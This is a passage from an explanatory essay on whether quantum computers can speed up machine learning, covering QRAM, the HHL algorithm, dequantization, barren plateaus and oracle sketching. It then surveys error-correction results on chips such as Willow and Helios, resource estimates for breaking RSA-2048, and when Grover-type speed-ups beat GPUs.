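The rows of X are the reviews, and I is the identity matrix. Training therefore means solving Aw = b, a system of a million linear equations in a million unknowns. This suits a quantum computer better than training a neural network does. Between matrix multiplications, a neural network applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and no gate can do that directly to amplitudes.

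### Loading the data

Twenty qubits have 2^20 amplitudes, enough to hold the million entries of b. But each gate has only a few adjustable settings, so a circuit that can produce any list of N amplitudes needs on the order of N gates. Loading the data can therefore cancel the whole speedup. If one layer of a neural network has 10,000 × 10,000 weights, an ordinary chip multiplies them by a list of numbers in about 2 × 10^8 FLOP, two for each weight. A quantum computer that first had to load the 10^8 weights would do about as much work before it began the multiplication.

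Some inputs don't need loading, because a short formula generates them. For data without such a formula, such as film reviews, most proposals assume a quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which would store N classical numbers and let the computer read all of them in superposition. Filling the memory would still take N steps, but many calculations could then use the stored data.

In the usual design, a read passes through a tree of switches in about log N steps, but the tree has about N switches, and a superposition of all addresses involves every one. If each switch needs outside control, the energy per read grows in proportion to N, and the memory is called active. In a passive memory, the energy grows more slowly than N. Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, argue that an active memory largely defeats its purpose, because the control hardware could often run a parallel classical algorithm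 just as fast. Aaronson makes the same point in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, noting that a classical machine with a processor for every stored number could solve N linear equations in about (log N)² steps.

Standard error correction makes any QRAM active, because a classical controller has to keep checking every qubit. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (2025) points out that the DRAM in ordinary computers is also active but usually draws less power than the processor. An active QRAM might likewise be tolerable if each cell used very little energy compared with the quantum computer.

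Jaques and Rattew thought the designs they knew were unlikely to yield a passive memory that needs little energy at any size. *Scalable Passive QRAM* (2026) claims to have found a design that needs energy proportional only to log N per reading. According to *From Bits to Qubits* (2026), a passive memory probably can't have full error correction, so its parts must also be very reliable, and an error-corrected computer must somehow be able to read from it. Nobody has built a large QRAM of either kind.

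### Solving the equations

Suppose the data are loaded. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, gave a method that can solve N equations, in a limited sense, in a number of steps that grows only as log N. A system of two equations shows how it works:

¾x₁ + ¼x₂ = 1
¼x₁ + ¾x₂ = 0

The matrix multiplies vectors along (1, 1) by 1 and vectors along (1, −1) by ½. These factors are its eigenvalues. The right-hand side, (1, 0), has equal parts along the two directions, so solving the equations means dividing the first part by 1 and the second by ½.

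The quantum computer starts in the state |b⟩, whose amplitudes are the entries of b. It then evolves as if A were its energy, so each part rotates at a rate set by its eigenvalue. A quantum Fourier transform, as in Shor's algorithm, records these rates in a second set of qubits. Next, the machine rotates one extra qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is C/λ, where λ now stands for the eigenvalue and C is the smallest eigenvalue, here ½. That amplitude is ½ for the first part and 1 for the second. The machine then erases the record of the rates by reversing the steps that produced it, and measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, which has a probability of 62.5%, the two parts are left in the correct ratio of 1 to 2. Otherwise the machine has to start again.

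The solution is (1.5, −0.5), so the final amplitudes are 0.95 and −0.32. Measuring the state gives the first entry 90% of the time and the second 10%, and doesn't reveal the minus sign.

By the estimate of Harrow and colleagues, the number of steps grows as

log(N) s²κ²/ε,

where s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and ε is the error. A good classical method takes about N s√κ log(1/ε) steps. For a million equations with s = 100, κ = 100 and an error of 1%, the quantum formula gives 2 × 10^11 and the classical one 5 × 10^9. These figures ignore constant factors, and later versions of the quantum algorithm grow roughly in proportion to s and κ, which would bring its count down to about 2 × 10^7. Still, an exponential advantage in N can easily disappear in the other terms. In the film-review task, a larger penalty λ reduces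 κ, but it also makes the classifier ignore fainter patterns in the data.

According to Aaronson, the exponential advantage holds only if the machine can load b and apply A quickly, κ stays small, and the user wants only a few facts about the solution. If any part of the calculation takes a number of steps that grows as a power of N, the advantage is lost. Harrow and colleagues showed how to turn any quantum calculation into a system of equations that meets these conditions, so some such systems are very probably hard for ordinary computers. Those systems are artificial, however, and a practical problem that meets the conditions may also have a fast classical solution.

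### Tang's classical algorithm

This happened to a quantum algorithm that had looked like one of the best examples. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash designed it to recommend products from a matrix of users' preferences. It assumes that users fall into a small number k of types, so that a matrix of rank k, which combines only k patterns, describes their preferences well. Once the data is in memory, the algorithm's running time grows only as a power of log(mn) for m users and n products. Every classical method then known took time proportional to m and n.

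The computer scientist Ewin Tang tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum recommendation algorithm, but she found one that could and described it in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018). The quantum algorithm needs its data stored in a tree that holds the squares of the entries and their partial sums. For the list (1, 2, 2, 4), the squares are 1, 4, 4 and 16, the two halves sum to 5 and 20, and the total is 25. A quantum computer uses these sums to prepare its state. An ordinary computer can use them to pick an entry at random with probability proportional to its square. For example, it reaches the last entry by going right with probability 20/25 and then right again with probability 16/20, which gives 16/25. Tang's algorithm picks a small number of important rows and columns in this way, finds the main patterns in them,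 and samples a recommendation.

The running time of Tang's classical algorithm also grows only as a power of log(mn), so the quantum algorithm lost its exponential advantage. But the first version was too slow to be practical, because its running time also grew roughly as k^12, where k is the number of types of user. Ten types give a factor of 10^12, though Tang expected the scaling to improve.

It has improved, and there now seems to be a limit. In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) use a number ρ to describe a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, divided by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. For linear equations with κ and the error held fixed, quantum algorithms need about ρ readings of the data, and the best algorithms of Tang's type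 need about ρ⁴. They prove that in the worst case no classical algorithm with this kind of access can do much better. The hard matrices have about ρ² rows, so for ρ = 100 a classical computer has to read a large part of a table of 10^8 numbers, while a quantum computer makes on the order of 100 readings.

A fourth-power advantage is much larger than Grover's quadratic one. It holds for specially built matrices, though, and the count leaves out the resources needed to build and run the QRAM. The main proof came from GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model. Chakrabarti and colleagues say they checked it independently, but the result is new.

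Tang's method works well only when ρ is small. A matrix with mostly zero entries and a small κ has a ρ of about √N, so her result doesn't rule out an exponential advantage for the sparse equations that Harrow and colleagues considered.

### Barren plateaus

A different approach imitates neural networks. The user builds a circuit whose gates have adjustable angles, runs it on the data, measures an error C, and changes the angles in whatever direction reduces C. In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google showed that this fails for a large class of randomly chosen circuits. The slope of C with respect to any angle θ averages zero, and its variance over random starting points satisfies

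Var(∂C/∂θ) ≤ c·b^(−n), with b > 1,

where c is a constant. Each added qubit therefore makes the landscape flatter by a constant factor. Researchers call such a landscape a barren plateau.

The simplest example has n qubits that start at 0, each rotated by its own angle θᵢ. The aim is to learn to do nothing, so C is one minus the probability that every qubit reads 0:

C = 1 − cos²(θ₁/2) cos²(θ₂/2) … cos²(θₙ/2).

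Differentiating with respect to θ₁ and averaging the square of the derivative over random angles gives a variance of (1/8)(3/8)^(n−1). With 50 qubits and random angles, the all-zero result has an average probability of 2^−50, or about one in 10^15. A billion runs of the circuit would almost certainly never produce it, and so would not show which way to adjust the angles.

Changing the measure of error removes this plateau. If C is the average probability that a single qubit reads 1, its slope with respect to θ₁ is sin θ₁/2n, which shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of qubits. But each qubit is then a separate problem that an ordinary computer can solve easily. Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that the known ways of guaranteeing that a circuit has no barren plateau also confine the calculation to a small part of the space of 2^n amplitudes. An ordinary computer can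 usually simulate that part, sometimes after a quantum computer has made some initial measurements. This argument rests on known cases and is not a general theorem. A circuit may still be trainable from a well-chosen starting point, and the argument does not cover some specially built problems.

Even without plateaus, finding the slopes takes many circuit runs. Calculating the slopes for all the weights in a neural network takes a few times as much computation as running the network once. The usual quantum method runs the circuit at two settings for every angle, and repeats each many times to average out the randomness of measurement. A circuit with a million angles would need two million settings for each round of adjustment.

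### Reading the answer

In 1973 the mathematician Alexander Holevo proved a limit on how much information anyone can get out of a quantum system. Suppose a sender chooses message x with probability pₓ and prepares the state ρₓ (unrelated to the ρ above). Whatever measurement the receiver makes, the information gained is at most

S(ρ̄) − Σ pₓ S(ρₓ),

where ρ̄ is the average state and S is the quantum version of entropy, in bits. The entropy of n qubits is at most n and never negative, so n qubits yield at most n bits (unless the receiver already holds other qubits entangled with them). For example, a sender could encode four messages in one qubit as |0⟩, |1⟩, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, but the receiver could learn at most one bit, not the two bits needed to tell four messages apart.

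This is a severe restriction for a large model. Forty qubits have enough amplitudes for a trillion weights, but measuring the qubits yields at most 40 bits per run. At 8 bits each, the weights contain 8 × 10^12 bits, so reading them out would require at least 2 × 10^11 runs of the entire training procedure, which would take more than six years at a thousand runs a second.

The film classifier needs far less information, only the sign of w·x for each new review. About 10,000 runs are enough to estimate a number like w·x to within 0.01, however many weights there are. A technique called classical shadows avoids repeating the runs for every review. The user measures many copies of the solution in randomly chosen ways, stores the results on an ordinary computer, and uses them to label any number of short reviews. This doesn't violate Holevo's theorem, because the stored record isn't detailed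 enough to reconstruct all the weights.

### Proved advantages

A quantum computer can learn some things that an ordinary one probably can't. The best-known example, by Yunchao Liu and colleagues in 2021, uses discrete logarithms. The first ten powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1 when divided by 11. Suppose the first five remainders are labelled "yes" and the last five "no". The rule is simple, but the labels look random to anyone who can't work out which power gave each remainder (its discrete logarithm). A quantum computer can learn the rule even for large numbers, because a version of Shor's algorithm finds the power quickly. An ordinary computer can do little better than guess, assuming that discrete logarithms are hard for it. In an abstract for CERN's *Quantum Technology Initiative Journal Club* (2024), Maria Schuld of the quantum computing company Xanadu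 gives the recipe for such examples as "just apply Shor somewhere!" Nobody has run Liu's example at a size that would challenge an ordinary computer, and real data sets are unlikely to have patterns based on discrete logarithms.

A second kind of advantage does not rely on assuming that certain problems are hard, because the data themselves are quantum states. Measuring whether a qubit is 0 or 1 destroys any record of whether it was in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 or (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. A joint measurement on two copies can reveal whether they agree in both respects at once. In 2022 a team from Google, Caltech, Harvard and elsewhere used this to learn properties of unknown states. For n-qubit states, a learner that measures one copy at a time can need a number of copies that grows as 2^n, however powerful its computer, while one that stores and compares pairs needs a number proportional to n. The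 team used up to 40 qubits, enough for two copies of a 20-qubit state, and saw a clear advantage despite the noise.

The chip itself prepared the states in that experiment. Spiropulu and Neven concede that practical use would also require entangled sensors and a way to transfer their quantum states to the computer. They argue that such systems could detect features of nature that are otherwise invisible, which seems a fair description of the proof. This approach doesn't help with text or images, which are classical data from the start.

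Spiropulu and Neven also describe a calculation on Google's Willow processor as the first AI-relevant algorithm on which a quantum computer outperformed classical supercomputers. The calculation measures how a disturbance spreads through many qubits, which can help determine a molecule's structure from magnetic resonance data. Google ran it on 65 qubits in 2025 and estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would take about 13,000 times as long using the best classical methods known at the time. The demonstration on actual molecules used small organic ones.

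### A memory advantage for classical data

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026), by Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, mainly from Caltech, Google and the company Oratomic, makes the strongest claim of a quantum advantage for ordinary data. They prove an advantage in memory, and film reviews are one of their examples.

Their method, quantum oracle sketching, needs no QRAM. Suppose a table assigns 0 or 1 to each of N addresses, and the machine receives M randomly chosen entries one at a time. For every entry equal to 1, it rotates the phase of the amplitude at that address by πN/M. It discards each entry after processing it. Each address comes up about M/N times, so the rotations at an address holding a 1 add up to about π, which flips the sign of the amplitude as a query in Grover's algorithm does. The error in each query is about N/M. To keep the overall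 error to ε, an algorithm that makes Q queries needs an error of about ε/Q in each, which takes about NQ/ε entries. Each query needs fresh data, so the total is about NQ²/ε entries.

An ordinary computer that sees the same stream can try to remember what it needs. In the hard cases, useful facts are scattered across blocks of N noisy entries. A memory of S bits can carry at most S bits from one block to the next, so over M/N blocks the computer collects at most SM/N bits. If the task requires Q_C bits and M is about NQ², then

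S ≥ Q_C/Q², up to a constant factor.

A quadratic speed-up such as Grover's makes Q² about equal to Q_C, so it gives no memory advantage. For problems with a much larger gap in queries, the memory advantage can be exponential. Zhao and colleagues prove that a quantum computer whose size grows only as a power of log D can train a classifier with D features, while no classical computer with memory below about D^0.99 can do so from the same amount of data. The result requires that the data are sparse, κ is small, and the review to be labelled is not borderline. The proof doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute.

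They calculated that, on real film reviews and gene-activity data, fewer than 60 logical qubits (qubits protected by error correction) would match the accuracy of streaming algorithms that use ten thousand times as much memory, and of methods that store the whole data set and use a million times as much. They didn't run this on hardware, and they predicted the final accuracy from the theory instead of simulating the full circuits. They left for later work any comparison with classical methods tailored to each data set. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which fits easily in a phone's memory.

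The method doesn't save time either, because it has to process every sample. Zhao and colleagues accept that an ordinary computer with enough memory takes comparable time and may be faster in practice. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a blog post about the work, says that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but that this would require a correspondingly large data set and processing time. At a billion samples a second, 10^80 samples would take 10^71 seconds. A more plausible use is at a particle collider, which produces data faster than anyone can store them and keeps perhaps one event in a hundred thousand. The post also says that the results don't imply any immediate use for large language models.

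*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) tested the method on matching DNA sequences. In an exact simulation with 32 sequences, 8,192 samples were enough to find a related sequence 99% of the time. But compiling just 1,024 samples from a smaller data set into a nine-qubit circuit took 398,000 two-qubit gates, even after combining repeated samples, which Markidis judged impractical on current machines. Preparing the circuit in advance also loses the proved memory advantage. To keep it, a quantum computer would have to stay coherent, or correct its errors, for the whole data stream while new data controlled the calculation, which present machines generally can't do.

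### Quantum simulation as a source of data

The most promising way for quantum computers to help AI may be by producing training data. Chemists already train neural networks on calculated energies and forces to predict how new molecules behave, which takes a tiny fraction of the time the calculations would. These predictions are only as good as the calculations, which are least reliable when the electrons are strongly correlated, as they often are in metal compounds. A quantum computer could calculate such cases accurately, and an ordinary AI could learn from the results. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* explains that a property may be very hard to calculate from first principles but often varies smoothly from one system to the next, so a model can learn it from examples.

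Loading and readout are much less of a problem here, because a short description of the molecule specifies the calculation and the answer may be a single energy. Examples would be limited at first, since one machine would take fourteen months to calculate 10,000 molecules at an hour each.

Spiropulu and Neven give an example from fusion research. To model how a fuel pellet ignites, physicists need to know how a dense plasma slows fast alpha particles, but the experiments require conditions like those in Jupiter's core and last a few nanoseconds at most. They estimate that one second of such data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars, whereas a large enough quantum computer could simulate the process. They also accept that classical methods can sometimes approximate a molecule's lowest-energy state well, so the case for quantum data is stronger for systems that change over time. Better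 data of this kind would improve AI models of chemistry and materials, but would do little to reduce the computing needed to train a language model.

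## Error-corrected quantum hardware: how far it is from useful speed

Grover's and Shor's algorithms assume gates that never fail. In the best large machines of 2024, about one two-qubit gate in a thousand failed, while many applications need fewer than one error in ten billion operations, according to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024). With one error per thousand gates, a circuit of 1,000 gates runs without error 37% of the time, and a circuit of 10,000 gates about once in 22,000 attempts.

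Much of the difficulty comes from decoherence, in which a qubit's surroundings pick up information about its state. Two Hadamard gates in a row return |0⟩ to itself only because of interference. If a stray photon carries away information about whether the qubit is 0 or 1 between the gates, the interference disappears and the result is random, even if nobody ever measures the photon. The qubits on Google's Willow chip typically hold their states for less than 100 microseconds.

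### Finding errors without reading the data

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. Nobody can copy an unknown qubit, but two gates can spread the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ over three qubits as a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. The machine then uses extra qubits to measure whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. If the first qubit has flipped, the state is a|100⟩ + b|011⟩. In both parts of this superposition the first pair disagrees and the second pair agrees, so the measurement shows which qubit to flip back without revealing anything about a and b. Real errors are often slight rotations, but the measurement turns each one into either a complete flip or no flip. If each qubit flips with probability p and the checks themselves are perfect, the code fails only when at least two qubits flip, which has a probability of about 3p², or three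 in a million for p = 0.1%.

This code can't correct the other kind of error, which changes the sign of b. The surface code corrects both kinds. It has d² data qubits in a square grid and d² − 1 measuring qubits between them, so one logical qubit takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits, or 17 for d = 3, 49 for d = 5 and 97 for d = 7. Half of the measuring qubits check their neighbours for flips, and the other half check for changes of sign. Checks can go wrong too, so the machine repeats them all in every cycle, and an ordinary computer called the decoder works out which errors most likely caused the results.

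The number d is the code's distance. A chain of d errors running right across the grid changes the logical qubit without setting off any check. If just over half of the chain occurs, the decoder takes the missing part for the likelier error, "corrects" it, and so completes the chain. A failure therefore needs at least (d + 1)/2 errors, which leads to the approximate formula

ε_d = A (p/p_thr)^((d+1)/2).

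Here ε_d is the logical error rate per cycle, A is a constant, p is the physical error rate, and p_thr is a threshold, about 1% for the surface code. Below the threshold, increasing the distance by two divides the logical error rate by Λ = p_thr/p. Above it, a larger code does worse than a smaller one because the extra qubits add more errors than the checks can remove. The threshold theorem, which several groups proved in the late 1990s, shows that a machine below its threshold can reliably run a computation of any length if it uses enough qubits.

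### Willow

*Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reported that Google's distance-5 code narrowly outperformed its distance-3 codes. The Willow experiment, published in *Nature* in December 2024, was the first to show clearly that a surface code was below the threshold. Willow is a superconducting chip with 105 qubits. The team ran a distance-7 code on 101 of them: 49 data qubits, 48 measuring qubits and 4 that return stray qubits to the states 0 and 1. For comparison, they ran four distance-5 codes and nine distance-3 codes on different parts of the same chip. They stored a known logical state for up to 250 cycles, read it out, and checked whether the decoder's answer matched.

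Each increase of two in the code's distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, and the distance-7 code made an error in 0.143% of cycles. It kept its state for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. Even so, after 250 cycles the stored value would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

At Willow's quality, reaching an error rate of 10^-6 from 0.143% means cutting errors by a factor of 1,430. Each increase of two in the code distance cuts them by a factor of 2.14, so ten increases are needed (2.14^9 is 941 and 2.14^10 is 2,014). That gives a distance of 27 and, by the formula, 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit. Google Quantum AI and collaborators arrived at the same number. For an error rate of 10^-10, the distance is 51 and the count is 5,201. Halving the physical error rate would double Λ, and 1,457 qubits would then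 be enough for 10^-10.

Other errors don't follow the formula. To reach very low error rates with few qubits, the team also ran a simpler code that corrects only one kind of error at a time. In 20 billion cycles they saw six bursts, each disturbing about 30 neighbouring qubits at once. The bursts had no known cause and kept the error rate from falling below about 10^-10. They came roughly once an hour, compared with every ten seconds on earlier chips. *Beyond NISQ* (2025) calls the improvement encouraging but not certain to be enough for long computations.

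### Results to December 2026

Helios, a machine from the American-British company Quantinuum with 98 barium ions as qubits, now has the lowest logical error rate. Electric fields hold the ions and can bring any two together for a gate. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used a colour code on Helios. A colour code needs fewer qubits than a surface code of the same distance but has more complicated checks. At distance 7, they ran 29,000 trials of 20 cycles each and saw three failures, or about 5 × 10^-6 per cycle. With so few failures, the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice that. The suppression factor was 12.

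Much of the improvement came from dealing with ions that had leaked out of the two energy levels that represent 0 and 1. Laser pulses returned most of them to those levels, and the machine regularly swapped data ions with freshly reset ones. Adding the pulses cut the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

Helios is far slower than Willow, though. Cooling the ions before each batch of gates takes about two milliseconds. Lavasani and colleagues don't give a cycle time in their main results, but they describe decoders that need 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per cycle as ten times faster than the machine, which implies that each machine cycle takes at least a few milliseconds.

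| Machine | Physical qubits | Logical qubits tested | Logical error rate per cycle | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow (superconducting), 2024 | 105 | 1 at distance 7 | 1.4 × 10^-3 | 1.1 microseconds |
| Helios (ions), Helix code, September 2026 | 98 | 2 in 20 physical qubits | about 5 × 10^-5 | at least a few milliseconds |
| Helios (ions), colour code, October 2026 | 98 | 1 at distance 7 | 5 × 10^-6 | at least a few milliseconds |

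Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives a better figure for Willow, 7.7 × 10^-4. The Helix result comes from *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), which also found that increasing the number of physical qubits from 10 to 20 cut the error rate by a factor of 4.5. Helix's error rate in the table follows from Quantinuum's statement that the October result was ten times better.

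A quantum computer has to run gates on encoded data as well as store it. At distance 5, Helios made about seven errors in 100,000 logical two-qubit gates, compared with 95 in 100,000 for the same gates on bare ions. Helios doesn't have enough ions for two logical qubits at distance 7. Gates are harder on superconducting chips, where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. In December 2026 a Chinese team published a set of logical gates on the 107-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.2 chip, made by merging and splitting patches of surface code and moving the boundaries between them (Wang 2026, *China Science Daily*). At distance 3, the average fidelity was 85% for a Hadamard gate but only 64% for a CNOT, which was enough to prove that the logical qubits were entangled but not to calculate anything. The team's simulations suggest that physical error rates have to fall by about half before larger codes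 make these gates clearly better.

Even perfect versions of these gates would not give a quantum advantage, because an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Hadamard gates, CNOTs and quarter-turns of phase. A quantum computer also needs a gate such as the Toffoli or the T gate (an eighth-turn of phase). The usual way to run one on encoded data is to prepare a "magic state" and then use it up. The decoder has to keep up during this process, because the next operation depends on its output. Lavasani and colleagues did all their decoding afterwards and identify magic states as the missing component.

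*Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that errors in IBM's surface-code memory fall as the code distance grows, at least on selected parts of its Nighthawk chip. IBM's earlier chips were poorly suited to the surface code. *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025) reports that ten cycles took about 80 microseconds, seven times slower than Willow, because the qubits had fewer neighbours and spent much of each cycle waiting. UA.News' *IBM completed a complex quantum computation in 15 minutes* reports that IBM and the University of Chicago have also run a circuit with 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. The task was random circuit sampling, which has no direct practical use.

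Neutral-atom machines hold atoms in beams of laser light and can move them, as Helios moves its ions. In *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer*, Bluvstein and colleagues (2025) used up to 448 atoms to demonstrate every ingredient of a universal machine, including a surface code below its threshold by a factor of 2.14, though they measured this over only four rounds. A cycle generally takes around a millisecond because the atoms have to be moved and imaged. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that the company Atom Computing has since shown errors falling as the code gets larger, over many rounds, and that its competitor QuEra has needed only about two physical qubits per logical qubit, though only for memory.

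The number of logical qubits is, on its own, a poor measure of a machine. Infleqtion, another neutral-atom company, announced 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that the code has distance 2. Such a code can detect an error but not identify it, so the user must discard the run. If 1% of runs survive a circuit of a given length, only 0.01% survive one twice as long.

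### Roadmaps

Quantinuum (2026) expects its first universal fault-tolerant computer, Apollo, to be available by 2029, and says Helios's accuracy is already in the target range. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that the company projects 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion would take about 30,000 physical qubits. UA.News' *Quantinuum claims quantum error correction record* gives the company's figure for a superconducting machine as about 900,000.

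The measured suppression factors roughly support both projections. At Willow's factor of 2.14, an error rate of 10^-12 requires a code distance of 63, or about 7,900 physical qubits per logical qubit. At a factor of 12, a colour code comes close to 10^-12 at distance 19, which requires 271 data qubits and 270 check qubits. At that size, 100 logical qubits would need about 54,000 ions, not 30,000, unless the hardware improves or the check ions are reused for several groups in turn. Both figures also assume that no error floor like Willow's appears. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who wasn't involved, told New Scientist that it remains to be seen whether errors stay as low in more complex operations.

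IBM announced in 2025 that its Starling computer would run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits by 2029. IBM's experiment with 70 logical qubits ran about 2,900 of the operations listed above, more than 10,000 times fewer. Google said in 2021 that it wanted to build a machine with a million physical qubits by 2029, and its Willow chip has 105. The next milestone on Google's roadmap is a single logical qubit with an error rate of 10^-6, about 770 times lower than Willow's best figure.

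Developers have sometimes met their targets for physical qubits. In 2020 IBM promised a chip with more than 1,000 by 2023, and delivered it. The higher count did little for error correction, however, and IBM's chips since then have had fewer but better qubits. Progress in logical error rates is more impressive. The best published rate fell by a factor of nearly 300 between Willow's first result and October 2026, but this came from switching to a slower kind of machine, so the trend can't simply be extrapolated.

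*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) expects early practical uses, such as certified random numbers and some physics simulations, to become possible with 10^6 to 10^9 operations, and chemistry, materials, code-breaking and optimisation with 10^9 to 10^12. Helios can run about 10^4 logical gates per error, about a hundredth of the 10^6 at the bottom of the first range.

### How large a machine would break RSA-2048

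RSA-2048 is a widely used form of encryption that anyone could break by factoring a 2,048-bit number. This task is a good measure of how large a useful quantum computer has to be, because it is exactly defined and researchers have estimated the hardware it requires many times. Around 2010, they estimated that it would take about a billion physical qubits.

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) lowered the estimate for factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer to 20 million noisy qubits running for eight hours. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits connected only to their neighbours, one error per thousand gates, a cycle time of one microsecond, and a control system that takes ten microseconds to react to a measurement. Under the same assumptions, Gidney (2025) estimated that fewer than a million noisy qubits could do it in less than a week.

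Three changes account for most of the reduction. The first is in the arithmetic and builds on work by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher. Shor's algorithm computes a remainder of up to 2,048 bits. The machine can work out the result modulo thousands of small prime numbers, one after another, and add up only the leading bits of the answer, so it doesn't need the 2,048 or more logical qubits that people had assumed were necessary to hold the whole remainder. Gidney's example uses 25,000 primes of 22 bits each. The leading bits are only approximately right, but they repeat with nearly the correct period. The original version of this method took about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 design, and Gidney cut the 2 trillion by a factor of more than 100.

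His second change was to store idle logical qubits in smaller patches, with extra checks shared across each group of patches. The third was to make magic states with fewer resources. Older designs distilled many poor magic states into a few good ones, while the new method gradually improves one state inside a single patch. None of the three changes requires better hardware.

Estimates in 2026 fell further by using a different error-correcting code. A surface code holds one logical qubit per patch. Quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes hold many in one block, but their checks connect qubits that are far apart. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses qLDPC codes to reduce the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 to about 100,000 physical qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that each qubit would need ten connections, some of them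 crossing, and that the run would take nearly a month. It adds that nobody has simulated the codes thoroughly or found an efficient decoder. For breaking the elliptic curve cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies, it considers half a million qubits on a plain grid more feasible. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) makes a similar choice for neutral atoms. It estimates that decoding qLDPC codes takes 30 to 100 milliseconds for now, and favours a balanced machine with several hundred thousand qubits.

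A million qubits of Willow's quality would not be enough for Gidney's week-long computation. A week contains 6 × 10^11 cycles of one microsecond, so at least a thousand logical qubits would have at least 6 × 10^14 opportunities for an error. At Willow's Λ of 2.14, reaching an error rate of 10^-15 per cycle takes a code distance of 81, or about 13,000 physical qubits for each logical one. Storage alone would therefore need about 13 million physical qubits. Gidney assumes one error per thousand gates, which corresponds to a Λ of about 10. His machine would also have to survive more than 150 hourly error bursts.

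So the machine has to be at least a thousand times larger, and most of its qubits have to be better than Willow's. But the theoretical estimates fell by a factor of more than 100 between 2019 and 2026, and there is no proof that they have stopped falling.

### When a quadratic speed-up pays

Slow gates matter a great deal for algorithms with a quadratic speed-up, such as Grover's, but hardly at all for factoring, which might take an ordinary supercomputer trillions of years.

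Suppose checking one candidate takes 1,000 operations. A GPU that performs 10^15 operations per second checks C = 10^12 candidates a second. A quantum computer that runs its logical gates one after another, at 10 microseconds each, needs 10 milliseconds per check, so it makes Q = 100 checks a second. Ten microseconds is a reasonable assumption because the 2019 factoring design would run 3 billion Toffoli gates in 8 hours, or one every 9.6 microseconds.

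The GPU searches N candidates in N/C seconds and the quantum computer in about √N/Q seconds. The two are equal when

√N = C/Q, and the time is then C/Q².

With these numbers, √N is 10^10 and the time is 10^12/10^4 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3 years. The GPU is faster for any shorter search. Against 1,000 GPUs, C is 1,000 times larger and the quantum computer catches up only after 3,000 years. Using 1,000 quantum computers as well brings the figure back to 3 years, but only if a quantum computer costs no more than a GPU.

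These figures are too favorable to the quantum computer. The 3 years become 16 with the exact number of Grover rounds, two runs of the check in each round, and an ordinary search that ends halfway through the list on average. The calculation also favors the quantum computer by counting a whole FLOP as a single quantum gate.

In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020; journal version 2021), Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google concluded that the prospects for quadratic speed-ups in general looked poor with the codes and designs of the time, even under assumptions that favoured the quantum computer. Quartic speed-ups, which reduce M steps to the fourth root of M, looked much better, for reasons that the numbers above illustrate.

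| Speed-up | Draws level with one GPU after | Draws level with 1,000 GPUs after |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, M to M^(1/2) | 3 years | 3,000 years |
| Cubic, M to M^(1/3) | 17 minutes | 9 hours |
| Quartic, M to M^(1/4) | 22 seconds | 4 minutes |

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer examined which applications reach the break-even point soon enough, and at a small enough problem size, to be worth running. They compared a single GPU with a hypothetical future machine that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per gate, and set two weeks as the longest acceptable running time. By the formula above, each operation in the check adds 10^5 seconds to the break-even time, so a quadratic speed-up meets the two-week limit only if a check takes 12 operations or fewer, and hardly any useful check is that simple. They concluded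 that many often-cited applications won't give a practical advantage without much better algorithms.

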